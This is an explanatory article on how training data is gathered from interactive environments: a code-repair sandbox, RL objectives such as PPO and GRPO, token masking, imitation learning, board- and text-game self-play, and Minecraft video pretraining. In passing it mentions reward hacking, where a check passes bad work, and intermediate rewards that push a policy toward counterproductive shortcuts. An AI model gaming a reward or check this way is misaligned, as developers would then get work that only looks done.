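# Collecting Training Data from Interactive Environments: Games, Code Execution and Web Browsing

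## How an environment produces training data

Large language models acquire most of their general ability from text that people wrote. Developers then adjust them in post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into supervised training on example responses, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Each of these can use records of actions instead of finished text. A model plays a game, runs code or looks something up on the web, and software records what the model did and what happened next. The program or service that responds to the model is its environment. A text corpus is fixed before training starts, whereas an environment responds to each action as the model takes it, including actions that nobody has tried before.

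### One repair task from start to finish

Suppose a small Python project contains a function, `median`, that returns the wrong number for lists of even length. A test checks that the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5, but the function returns 3. A developer asks a language model to fix the function and gives it one tool, which runs a shell command on an isolated machine (a sandbox) and returns the command's output. An Amazon team used this arrangement for its coding agent when post-training an open model with 106 billion parameters (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, *Rufus-Air*, 2026).

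The model runs the tests and receives the error message. It prints the source file, finds that the code picks the upper of the two middle elements, rewrites that line and runs the tests again. They pass. The model then writes a closing message that contains no command, and the attempt ends.

The sandbox and its files are the environment. The error message and the printed file are observations, and the commands are actions. The model is the policy, a probability distribution over next actions given everything observed so far. One run from the instruction to the closing message is an episode, and its full record is a trajectory, or rollout. The sandbox then runs the test suite on the final files to check whether the function works. The test suite is the verifier, and the reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

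*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) defines the same loop as a Markov decision process, with states $s$, actions $a$, a transition rule $P(s_{k+1} \mid s_k, a_k)$ for how the environment responds, and a reward $R(\tau)$ given at the end for the trajectory $\tau$. The states have to be whole interaction histories because most of the project is out of view at any moment, and the only part of the source file available to the model is what an earlier command printed.

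The harness is the software between the model and the sandbox. In the system that Chang and colleagues built, it takes in a task and returns the trajectory, the reward and the reason the episode ended to the trainer. An episode may end because the model finishes, uses up its allowance of tool calls or runs out of context, but it may also end because the sandbox fails to boot or the tests time out. Scoring a sandbox failure or test timeout as 0 would penalise the model for an infrastructure fault, so the team tagged such attempts as aborted and removed them before calculating anything from the rewards.

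### Who acts, who sets the task and who checks

The model acted in this example, but a stronger model, a conventional program, or a programmer whose commands were logged could have repaired the function instead. A developer wrote the task, which could instead have come from the history of a real project or from a model that invents exercises. Tests checked the result. Other environments use the rules of a game, an answer key, a person, or another language model acting as judge.

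These choices are largely independent, and each can fail in its own way. Demonstrators can be clumsy, tasks can be impossible, and a check can pass bad work, which allows reward hacking. Chang and colleagues combined the choices differently from stage to stage. Their coding tasks came partly from a program that generates terminal exercises and partly from changes proposed to public software projects, and they used tests to check the solutions. For their search agent, they took questions from an existing collection and had a language model grade the answers, though it did not always give the same answer the same grade. In a stage on general tool use, they dropped any task that neither a stronger model nor their own ever solved, to guard against impossible tasks.

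### How trajectories change the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that fix how probable each next token is, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Training on trajectories pushes the probabilities of recorded tokens up or down. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced the algorithm GRPO, gives a common form for the direction of the push:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} w_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

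Here $q$ is the task, $o$ is an output of $|o|$ tokens, and $\pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to token $t$, given the task and the earlier tokens. Training makes the token more likely if the coefficient $w_t$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The methods differ in where the outputs come from and how they set $w_t$.

**Behaviour cloning** takes its trajectories from a demonstrator, often a person, and sets $w_t = 1$ throughout. This is ordinary supervised learning on a dataset $D$:

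$$J_{\text{BC}} = \mathbb{E}_{(q,o)\sim D}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

No reward enters. The quality of the data rests on whoever chose the demonstrators.

**Filtered fine-tuning** has a model make the attempts and uses the verifier to select among them. With $\mathbb{1}(o)$ equal to 1 for an attempt that passed and 0 for one that failed, and $\pi_{\text{s}}$ the model that made the attempts, the objective becomes

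$$J_{\text{FFT}} = \mathbb{E}_{q,\;o\sim\pi_{\text{s}}}\left[\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_t \mathbb{1}(o)\,\log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})\right]$$

If three of eight attempts at `median` pass, the model trains only on those three. Training gives a lucky pass the same weight as a well-reasoned one.

**Reward models** serve tasks that have no test. No program can measure whether an explanation of the bug is clear, though a person can usually say which of two explanations is clearer. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. The researchers then fitted a scoring model $r$ to all the pairs in each ranking of $K$ responses by minimising

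$$L = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\right]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the contractor preferred, $y_l$ the other one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns a gap in scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means even odds, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance that people prefer the higher-scoring response. The scores are only as firm as the judgments behind them. The contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of contractors outside their training group with 69.6% accuracy. Developers can use such a model without touching the policy's weights, by sampling several answers and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), or they can use its score as the reward in reinforcement learning.

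**Policy-gradient training** learns from failures too. Its coefficient is the advantage $\hat{A}_t$, an estimate of how much better things went than expected at that point. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which typically takes the expectation from a second network, the value model, which predicts the reward still to come. If the value model predicts 0.4 for the `median` episode before the edit and 0.9 after it, the simplest estimate of the edit's advantage is 0.5.

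Trajectories are slow to collect, so developers want several training steps from each batch. With the plain policy gradient, Schulman and colleagues found, this often produces destructively large changes. Their remedy compares the model in training with $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that collected the batch, through the ratio $\rho_t = \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{old}}(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$, and maximises

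$$L^{\text{CLIP}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\right]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token that had probability 0.10 at collection, the objective stops growing once the probability rises to 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, or falls to 0.08 if it is negative. The minimum makes this limit one-sided, so if an update has wrongly made a good token less likely, the full gradient still raises its probability. On seven simulated robot-control tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, the clipped version averaged 0.82 and the version without any limit averaged −0.39.

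Clipping restrains each round of updates, but many small rounds can still carry a model a long way. The KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, ties the policy to the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. In the InstructGPT recipe the reward became

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\,k(x,y), \qquad k(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

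so that a response costs reward if the policy has made it much more likely than it originally was. The aim was to keep the policy from over-optimising an imperfect reward model. Practice varies with the kind of check. Chang and colleagues set $\beta$ to zero for mathematics and science problems, where programs checked the answers. They kept a small penalty, 0.001, for the search agent with its model judge, because without it the randomness of the policy's choices drifted steadily upwards.

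### GRPO and the eight attempts

PPO's value model is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when the only reward arrives at the last token. GRPO, group relative policy optimization, does without one. As *DeepSeekMath* describes it, the policy makes $G$ attempts at the same task, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s_r}$$

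Here $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$, and $\bar r$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token of attempt $i$ gets the value $\hat{A}_i$, which then goes into PPO's clipped objective. The KL term moves from the reward to the loss.

Let the model attempt the `median` repair eight times and pass three times. The mean reward is 3/8 = 0.375, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625} \approx 0.484$. Each pass gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29 and each failure gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ −0.77. The eight values add up to zero. The update makes the commands in the three successful attempts more likely and those in the five failures less likely. Had only one attempt passed, it would have received +2.65 and each failure −0.38, so a rare success weighs more. (Some implementations divide by $G-1$ when they compute the standard deviation, which gives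 +1.21 and −0.72 for the group with three passes.)

GRPO assigns credit coarsely. A failed attempt may have begun sensibly, by running the tests and opening the right file, but GRPO lowers the probability of those commands along with that of the bad edit. In mathematics, *DeepSeekMath* got better results by scoring each reasoning step separately, which required another model to do the scoring. Even without step scores, GRPO did better than fine-tuning on fresh attempts with the failures filtered out.

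Dividing by the standard deviation also causes a problem when the check is noisy, because it erases the size of the differences. Chang and colleagues calculate that in a group of 16, a lone success gets +3.75 whether it beat the rest by a full point or by a tenth of a point of partial credit. They dropped the division for their search agent, and in a paired comparison the run without it scored higher at every matched evaluation.

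### Leaving out the environment's replies

A trajectory mixes text from two origins. *Selective Rollout* (2026) lays it out as a prompt followed by observation, action, observation, action and so on, and sums the log-probabilities only over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of positions that hold the model's own tokens:

$$\log p_\theta(\tau) = \sum_{t\in\mathcal{A}} \log \pi_\theta(\tau_t \mid \tau_{<t})$$

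In the repair task, Python generated the error message, not the model, so making those words more or less probable does not improve the model's skill at repair and can do harm. In *ReToolSQL* (2026), where a model learns to query databases, the replies contain rows of data, and a loss over the whole trajectory would train the model to memorise the contents of particular databases. *Selective Rollout* also reports spikes in the gradient whenever the environment returned unexpected text. The usual solution is a mask, a list of zeros and ones that removes the environment's tokens from the loss and from PPO's ratio. The tokens stay in the model's context because the next command depends on them.

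The share of tokens excluded from the loss can be large. In the supervised data of Chang and colleagues, 27.0 billion of the 44.5 billion tokens counted towards the loss, and the rest were system messages, user turns and tool output. Masking mistakes are easy to miss, and Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, has a chapter on a masking bug that silently ruins supervised training. Storing the conversation as text and splitting it into tokens again later can also cause errors, because the new tokens may not match the ones the model produced. The Amazon team therefore saved the original tokens, with their masks, as each turn took place.

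### Why tasks must suit the model

If all eight attempts at `median` pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the group mean. Each attempt's advantage is then 0, and the group adds nothing to the reward-driven gradient. *DAPO* (2025) observes that groups in which every attempt passes become more common as the model improves, which leaves fewer useful groups in each batch. It therefore samples more tasks than needed and discards groups whose attempts all pass or all fail until the batch is full.

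That costs computing time, and *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) works out how much. If the model solves a task with probability $p$, the expected number of attempts before the set contains at least one success and one failure is

$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

which is 3 for $p = 0.5$, about 10 for $p = 0.1$ and 100 for $p = 0.01$. With groups of eight, a model that solves a task once in a hundred tries will fail all eight attempts 92% of the time.

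Uniform groups are common in practice. When Chang and colleagues ran their model eight times on each candidate question for the search agent, it solved 31.4% of the questions every time and 15.5% not once, so nearly half provided no training signal at that point. They kept the questions it solved one to three times. After this and an earlier filter, about 2,200 of 36,614 questions remained. Such a selection is suitable only for one model at one point in its training. In the team's mathematics and science training, tasks that had been too hard kept becoming useful as the model improved.

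Reinforcement learning and filtered fine-tuning can only reinforce successes that the model already achieves occasionally, whereas a demonstration can contain a solution the model would never have found. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of majority votes over many answers but not the chance that at least one of them was right. It concludes that training made the model more reliable at producing answers it could already reach, without adding much basic ability. Chang and colleagues found a less stark difference in coding, where the success rate on a single attempt rose by 7.3 points and the rate of at least one success in eight attempts rose by 2.3.

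### Data from the current model

A collection of repairs by skilled programmers does not contain the mistakes a model makes in its own attempts. A programmer who always closes brackets, for example, never demonstrates how to recover from an unclosed one. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that errors can compound when a mistake takes a policy into situations the demonstrations never covered. A policy trained to imitate an expert that errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations the expert meets can make as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes when it acts by itself for $T$ steps. With a 1% error rate and 50 steps, that is up to 25 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.5 if errors did not compound.

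In DAgger, the learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the right action, and the learner is retrained on the dataset with these labels added. The extra loss then grows roughly as $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over afterwards. For code repair $u$ is usually small, since a bad edit can be undone. If an early mistake ruins the whole episode, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the benefit disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid quadratic growth in the worst case, even if it can query the expert throughout.

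Reinforcement learning gets the same coverage without an expert. The current model's trajectories include its own mistakes, such as unclosed brackets, and the verifier's results separate the attempts that recovered from those that did not. *DeepSeekMath* isolated the value of fresh attempts by running filtered fine-tuning twice, once on outputs from the fixed starting model and once on outputs from the model as it changed. The two runs performed similarly early on, but the one using fresh data did clearly better later. That experiment used a small model on mathematics problems, without an environment. The gap is probably wider over long episodes, where errors compound.

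Data collected from a model also becomes outdated as the model trains. After an update, the stored attempts reflect an earlier version, so they include errors the model may no longer make and omit new ones. PPO's probability ratio compensates for small changes in the model, but a token contributes no gradient once its ratio has passed the clipping limit in the direction the update favours. Chang and colleagues took only two training steps from each batch of 512 search trajectories before collecting another, although a single trajectory could involve 100 tool calls. Their supervised stage, by contrast, went through the same nine million public examples three times. Systems that keep training while long episodes are still running need an explicit correction for attempts that began under older weights.

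## Self-play in board games and text games

Board games are the simplest source of checked data. The rules determine which moves are legal and who won, so nobody has to write tests or grade answers, and a computer can play millions of games unattended. In self-play, one model plays both sides and learns from the resulting games.

### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating human experts. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human examples. It started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random weights. For a position $s$, the network returns $(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $\mathbf{p}$ contains a probability for each move and $v$ is the predicted result for the player about to move,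 from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows a line of play until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search averages the value into the record of every move on the way there. At each step the simulation takes the move $a$ with the highest

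$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $Q$ is the move's average value so far, $P$ the network's probability for it, $N$ the number of visits it has had, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ a constant. The second term shrinks as visits accumulate, so the search starts with the moves the network favours and then concentrates on those that turned out well.

The visit counts, turned into probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, decide the move. For the first 30 moves the program picks moves in proportion to their visits, which gives variety, and after that it almost always plays the most visited one. When the game ends, the rules give the result $z$, +1 or −1, and the program stores $(s, \boldsymbol{\pi}, z)$ for every position. Training then minimises

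$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term pulls the forecast towards the actual result, the second pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's visit frequencies, and the third penalizes large weights. If the network gives move A a probability of 0.2 but 1,200 of the 1,600 simulations go through A, the target for A is 0.75. If the network forecasts 0.1 and the player goes on to win, the value error is $(1 - 0.1)^2 = 0.81$.

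Because the policy target comes from the search, the network can learn a good move from a lost game. This assigns credit far more finely than GRPO does. The search acts much like the expert in DAgger, since it labels every position the learner reaches with a better move.

The improved network makes the next search stronger, which in turn makes the next games stronger. In each round, the best network so far played 25,000 games, and training used positions from the latest 500,000 games. Every 1,000 training steps, a new version played 400 games against the current best and replaced it if it won more than 55%. Over three days, the program played 4.9 million games and was trained using 64 GPU workers and 19 CPU servers. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

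Silver and colleagues also trained an identical network on human games. It predicted professional moves better than the self-play network did, but the self-play program was beating it within 24 hours of training.

AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), applied the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. It set $z$ to 0 for a draw, cut the search to 800 simulations, and dropped the 400-game trial, so the latest network always played the next games. Training took 44 million games of chess in 9 hours, 24 million of shogi in 12 hours and 21 million of Go in 34 hours. It used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's AI chips, to play the games and 64 second-generation ones to train the networks, so most of the hardware produced data. In 100 games against the chess program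 Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest.

### Language models as players

A language model can play from a written description of the board. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a betting game with three cards) and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources that they value differently. Their main base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, Alibaba's open four-billion-parameter model. On each turn, the model writes out its reasoning and then a move, which the harness extracts and plays. At the end of the game, one player receives a reward of +1, 0 or −1, and the other receives the negative of that reward. They trained the models with a policy gradient and used no tree search.

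Because one model plays both sides, an advantage built into the game can distort the update. The first player in tic-tac-toe wins more often, whatever the quality of its moves. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate running average of the reward for each game $G$ and role $p$:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p(\tau), \qquad A_{G,p}(\tau) = R_p(\tau) - b_{G,p}$$

with $\alpha = 0.95$. If the averages settle at +0.4 for the first player and −0.4 for the second, a win earns the first player an advantage of 0.6 and the second player 1.4. When Liu and colleagues removed these averages, the model stopped reasoning and wrote bare moves, and its accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. A full run took about 25 hours on eight H100 GPUs.

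### Opponents of the right strength

A model that plays against itself always faces an opponent of equal strength. At first both sides blunder, so even a weak model wins about half its games. Once the model learns to exploit a mistake, it loses when it makes that mistake itself. Self-play therefore keeps producing the mix of successes and failures that training needs, without anyone having to grade difficulty.

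Liu and colleagues compared self-play with training against fixed opponents. Against Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, the learner won none of its games at step 16, 37.5% at step 128 and 62.5% at step 384. A self-play learner's win rate against its own version from 16 steps earlier stayed between 50% and 53% throughout. On reasoning tests, training against Gemini or another fixed model helped at first, but the gains then levelled off, and training against random moves made the model collapse.

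The researchers conclude that the learner was exploiting weaknesses in Gemini's play. The win rates don't establish this, because a learner that was improving overall would also win more. An even score in self-play doesn't show progress either, since two copies that learn nothing would also split their games. Measuring progress requires an outside opponent or another kind of test.

### Does the skill carry over?

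SPIRAL aimed to improve general reasoning. On eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge that were not used in training, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.0 to 44.5, and that of the 8-billion-parameter version rose from 39.5 to 49.6. Models that had already had more post-training gained less. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0 points, and a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.4.

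As a control, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same base models on 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B. The 4-billion-parameter model then scored 39.7, so imitation alone produced more than half of the gain. They also had GPT-4.1 label the reasoning in games and in mathematics solutions. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions, while expected-value calculation appeared in 78% of the games and 28% of the solutions. These counts are consistent with transfer, though other training that encourages longer reasoning might also raise them.

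*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reran SPIRAL's published code as the baseline for its own method, on the same base model, and got a weaker result.

| Test | Gain in SPIRAL (points) | Gain in the rerun (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +4.8 | +5.2 |
| AIME 2024 | +10.1 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | +7.1 | +3.4 |
| OlympiadBench | +8.5 | +1.4 |
| AMC 2023 | +19.2 | −5.0 |
| Minerva Math | +13.2 | +18.0 |
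| GPQA | +9.5 | +5.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | +11.3 | +6.7 |
| Average | +10.5 | +4.4 |

The competition scores in the rerun are coarse because AIME has 30 problems a year and this AMC set has 40. The fall on AMC amounts to two problems. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, averaged 32 attempts at each problem. Even so, the rerun's average gain is less than half the original, and half of that smaller gain comes from Minerva Math. Feng and colleagues argue that a reward for winning also reinforces tricks that are useful only in the game, such as remembering that a king beats a queen. Their method multiplies the advantage by GPT-4's rating of how abstract the reasoning is, and adds a bonus for reasoning that develops from turn to turn. The model trained this way averaged 43.3 on the eight tests, which is higher than the rerun's 37.5 but slightly below the figure Liu and colleagues first reported for plain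 SPIRAL.

This question is also hard to answer with Qwen models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse. One of several competing explanations is that the test questions had leaked into Qwen's training data. Given the first 60% of each problem, the Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500, while Llama-3.1-8B could reconstruct only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) finds the same pattern of contamination in Qwen3-8B and names MATH-500 and Minerva Math as the tests whose scores changed most under spurious rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that an unsuitable prompt format can also make a Qwen base model's starting score understate its ability,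 in which case some of the later gain is only the model getting used to the format.

Some of SPIRAL's evidence survives these objections. Random opponents did not help, and Octothinker-8B-Base, which derives from Llama, gained 8.0 points. The score on AIME 2025, where the benefit of random rewards largely vanished, rose from 6.2 to 13.3, but the gain in the rerun was only one problem.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the most informative controls so far. A language model wrote 26 new games to add to SPIRAL's three. Qwen3-32B played them against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate the records of its play before starting self-play of their own. For comparison, other copies of the smaller models imitated Qwen3-32B on the same number of tokens, taken either from SPIRAL's games alone or from logic and mathematics problems that involved no games. The scores are averages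 over 13 tests.

| Model | Start | SPIRAL's games | Non-game problems | GameSmith's games | Then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.6 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 62.7 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 42.7 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the teacher's written reasoning, and on the Qwen and GLM models it mattered little whether that reasoning was about games. Self-play then added 0.3 to 2.8 points. SPIRAL's games did not help Mistral-Nemo. Imitation lowered its score slightly, and self-play on those games brought it only to 42.9, while training on non-game problems added more than ten points.

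Training Qwen3-4B-Base on the GameSmith records improved its mathematics more than training on the non-game set did, even though 43% of the non-game set was competition mathematics. Increasing the number of game families from 4 to 23, with the number of records held constant, raised the average from 59.1 to 63.5. Adding more records of the same games stopped helping after about 1,000 records, so the training seems to have drawn out an ability the base model already had more than it taught a new one.

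Results are similarly mixed for a model that could already reason. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The model's average over seven tests rose from 60.7 to 62.8, but nearly all of the net gain came from one set of algebra questions, and its score on the science test GPQA fell from 39.4 to 34.9. The benefit was clearer when the trained model worked in a system of several models that debate or cooperate, which is closer to the turn-taking it had practised. Scores there rose by 3.5 points on average.

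Even transfer from one game to another is easy to overestimate. SPIRAL raised Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash from 18.7% to 59.5% across three training games and three unfamiliar ones. An ordinary instruction-tuned model reached 57.6%, so much of the gain may come from learning to follow the rules and produce legal moves. Transfer also depends on the kind of game. *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games* (Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues, 2026) found that skills from visuospatial games, such as exploring a map, transferred best.

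### What self-play needs

Games are designed to meet several conditions that most real tasks do not. One is that the rules must be fixed and available as a program. AlphaGo Zero used them to list the legal moves, work out the position after every simulated move and score the finished game. When a language model wrote the games for GameSmith, Li and colleagues could not assume the code was correct just because it ran. They denied the model access to the scoring code and had a second model implement the same written rules independently. If the two versions ever produced different results, they discarded the game.

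Self-play requires an environment that is easy to reset. In a 200-move Go game with 1,600 simulations per move, the program simulates 320,000 lines of play, all from positions it can restore exactly. An agent can't send a real email or place a real order 1,600 times to compare the results. SPIRAL needs fewer resets because it plays each game through only once, but it still needs a constant supply of new games.

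Finally, self-play needs a clear winner. Even in Go, human scoring is not well defined if play stops before the players have settled their borders, so Silver and colleagues used a stricter scoring rule in training. Tasks such as repairing a function or writing a report have no opponent whose loss would show that the work succeeded. The remedy in *Stratagem* makes the reward less clear-cut, because it includes GPT-4's assessment of the reasoning. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simple and leave open whether the approach would work in an open-ended world such as Minecraft.

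## Minecraft: learning from recorded play, then from practice

Self-play does not suit Minecraft, which has no opponent and no fixed end. In survival mode, a player starts with nothing in a newly generated world of blocks and gathers materials to make tools, which give access to better materials. People have posted an enormous amount of Minecraft video online, and OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) used it to train a policy that sees the ordinary game screen and takes 20 mouse and keyboard actions a second.

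Behaviour cloning needs a record of the player's actions, but a video shows only their effects. OpenAI explains in its summary of the project that text doesn't have this problem, because the "actions" in a sentence are its next words. To recover the actions missing from the videos, the team trained one model to infer the keystrokes and a second to imitate them. The second model then practised in the game.

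| Stage | Who played | Amount of play |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model that infers actions | Contractors, with logged keystrokes | 1,962 hours |
| Web video found by keyword search | People online | about 270,000 hours |
| Web video kept and labelled | People online | about 70,000 hours |
| Reinforcement learning | The policy | 1.4 million ten-minute episodes, or about 233,000 hours |

### Inferring the missing keystrokes

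OpenAI paid contractors $20 an hour to play a modified version of Minecraft that saved each frame along with the keyboard and mouse input. It used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that infers an action from the frames around it. The model takes in 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, and outputs an action for each frame. The team kept only the labels for the middle 64 frames, since those near the end of a clip have few later frames to infer from. On contractor play held back from training, the model got 90.6% of keypresses right and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement.

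The inverse dynamics model and the policy predict the same action $a_t$ from different frames $o$:

$$p_{\text{IDM}}(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t,\dots,o_T) \qquad\qquad \pi(a_t \mid o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

The inverse dynamics model only has to learn how the game responds to input, whereas the policy has to learn what people tend to do. When a player stands between a tree and a cave, the next action might be to chop, explore, eat or open the inventory, depending on plans that the screen does not show. But if the following frames show the view swinging towards the cave, the player almost certainly moved the mouse that way. Baker and colleagues found that training the inverse dynamics model was about a hundred times more data-efficient than training the policy on the same recordings. They also cloned policies from videos labelled by different versions of the inverse dynamics model. Crafting improved until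 the labelling model was trained on about 100 hours of contractor data, worth $2,000, and hardly improved after that.

*Pixels to Keys* (Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single accuracy figure can hide errors on rare keys. In the racing game Trackmania, players press the forward key four times as often as left or right, so a model that always predicts "forward" scores well overall. The NVIDIA team's model for Cyberpunk 2077, trained on about an hour of play, reached 91.1% accuracy. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false presses and has a maximum of 1, was 0.79 for the forward key but only 0.47 for the space bar. Some presses also have almost no visible effect, such as steering while the car is pushed up against a wall. OpenAI's labels were at least good enough to teach crafting, which depends on brief, uncommon actions such as opening the inventory.

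### A first policy from web video

Much of the video OpenAI found was unsuitable because it came from other game modes or had logos and players' faces over the picture. Workers sorted 8,800 frames into clean and unclean, and a classifier trained on their answers cut the 270,000 hours to about 70,000. The inverse dynamics model labelled this footage, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned to predict the labels.

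The policy could chop down trees, turn logs into planks and occasionally build a crafting table, which most later tools require. It made 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Further training to imitate about 3,000 hours of videos in which players start a new world made the policy build crafting tables 2.5 times as often, but gave it no new skills. Training it to imitate 420 hours of contractors building houses gave it new skills, including making wooden and stone tools.

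### Practice for a diamond pickaxe

Baker and colleagues trained the policy by reinforcement learning, with the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes of entering a new world. Proficient players usually need more than 20 minutes, or about 24,000 actions. A player must make a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone pickaxe to mine iron, a furnace to smelt the iron and an iron pickaxe to mine diamonds.

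The game records every item the player obtains, so it can serve as the verifier. The team rewarded each item on the way, up to the quantity a person might need. A log earned 1/8 of a point, a crafting table 1, an iron pickaxe 4, a diamond 8/3 and a diamond pickaxe 8. Collecting the full rewarded quantity of every item before the first diamond earned 24 points in total. These intermediate rewards could still encourage behavior that made later items harder to obtain. For example, the fastest way to collect stone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the next step, making a stone pickaxe, requires a crafting table.

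Training from random weights earned almost nothing. Gathering one log takes 60 consecutive "attack" actions, even for a player already facing a tree. If a random policy attacks half the time, it succeeds with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{60} \approx 9 \times 10^{-19}$$

The whole training run contained 16.8 billion frames. Even if each one had started a new attempt in front of a tree, the expected number of logs would have been about 0.000000015, so reinforcement learning had almost no successes to learn from. Imitation avoids this problem because people in the videos hold down the attack button until the log breaks.

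| Starting policy | Result after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Random weights | Never reliably collects logs |
| Cloned from web video | Mines iron ore and makes furnaces, but cannot smelt iron |
| Also cloned from early-game video, no KL term | Logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables only |
| Also cloned from early-game video, with KL term | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |
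| People with the same goal | Iron pickaxe in 57%, diamonds in 15%, diamond pickaxe in 12% |

The third row shows why the KL term mattered. The videos contain smelting, so the cloned policy may have some latent ability to smelt, but smelting earns no reward until the policy has iron ore and a furnace. Training that improves tree-chopping can overwrite the smelting skill before it earns any reward. The KL penalty preserves such skills until the policy can use them. Baker and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to 0.2 and reduced it by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds, to end near 0.03, which left the policy freer to depart from human habits.

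Each result comes from a single training run, but chance is unlikely to explain the large gap between the first and fourth rows. Practice took six days on 80 GPUs and 56,719 CPUs, most of which ran Minecraft.

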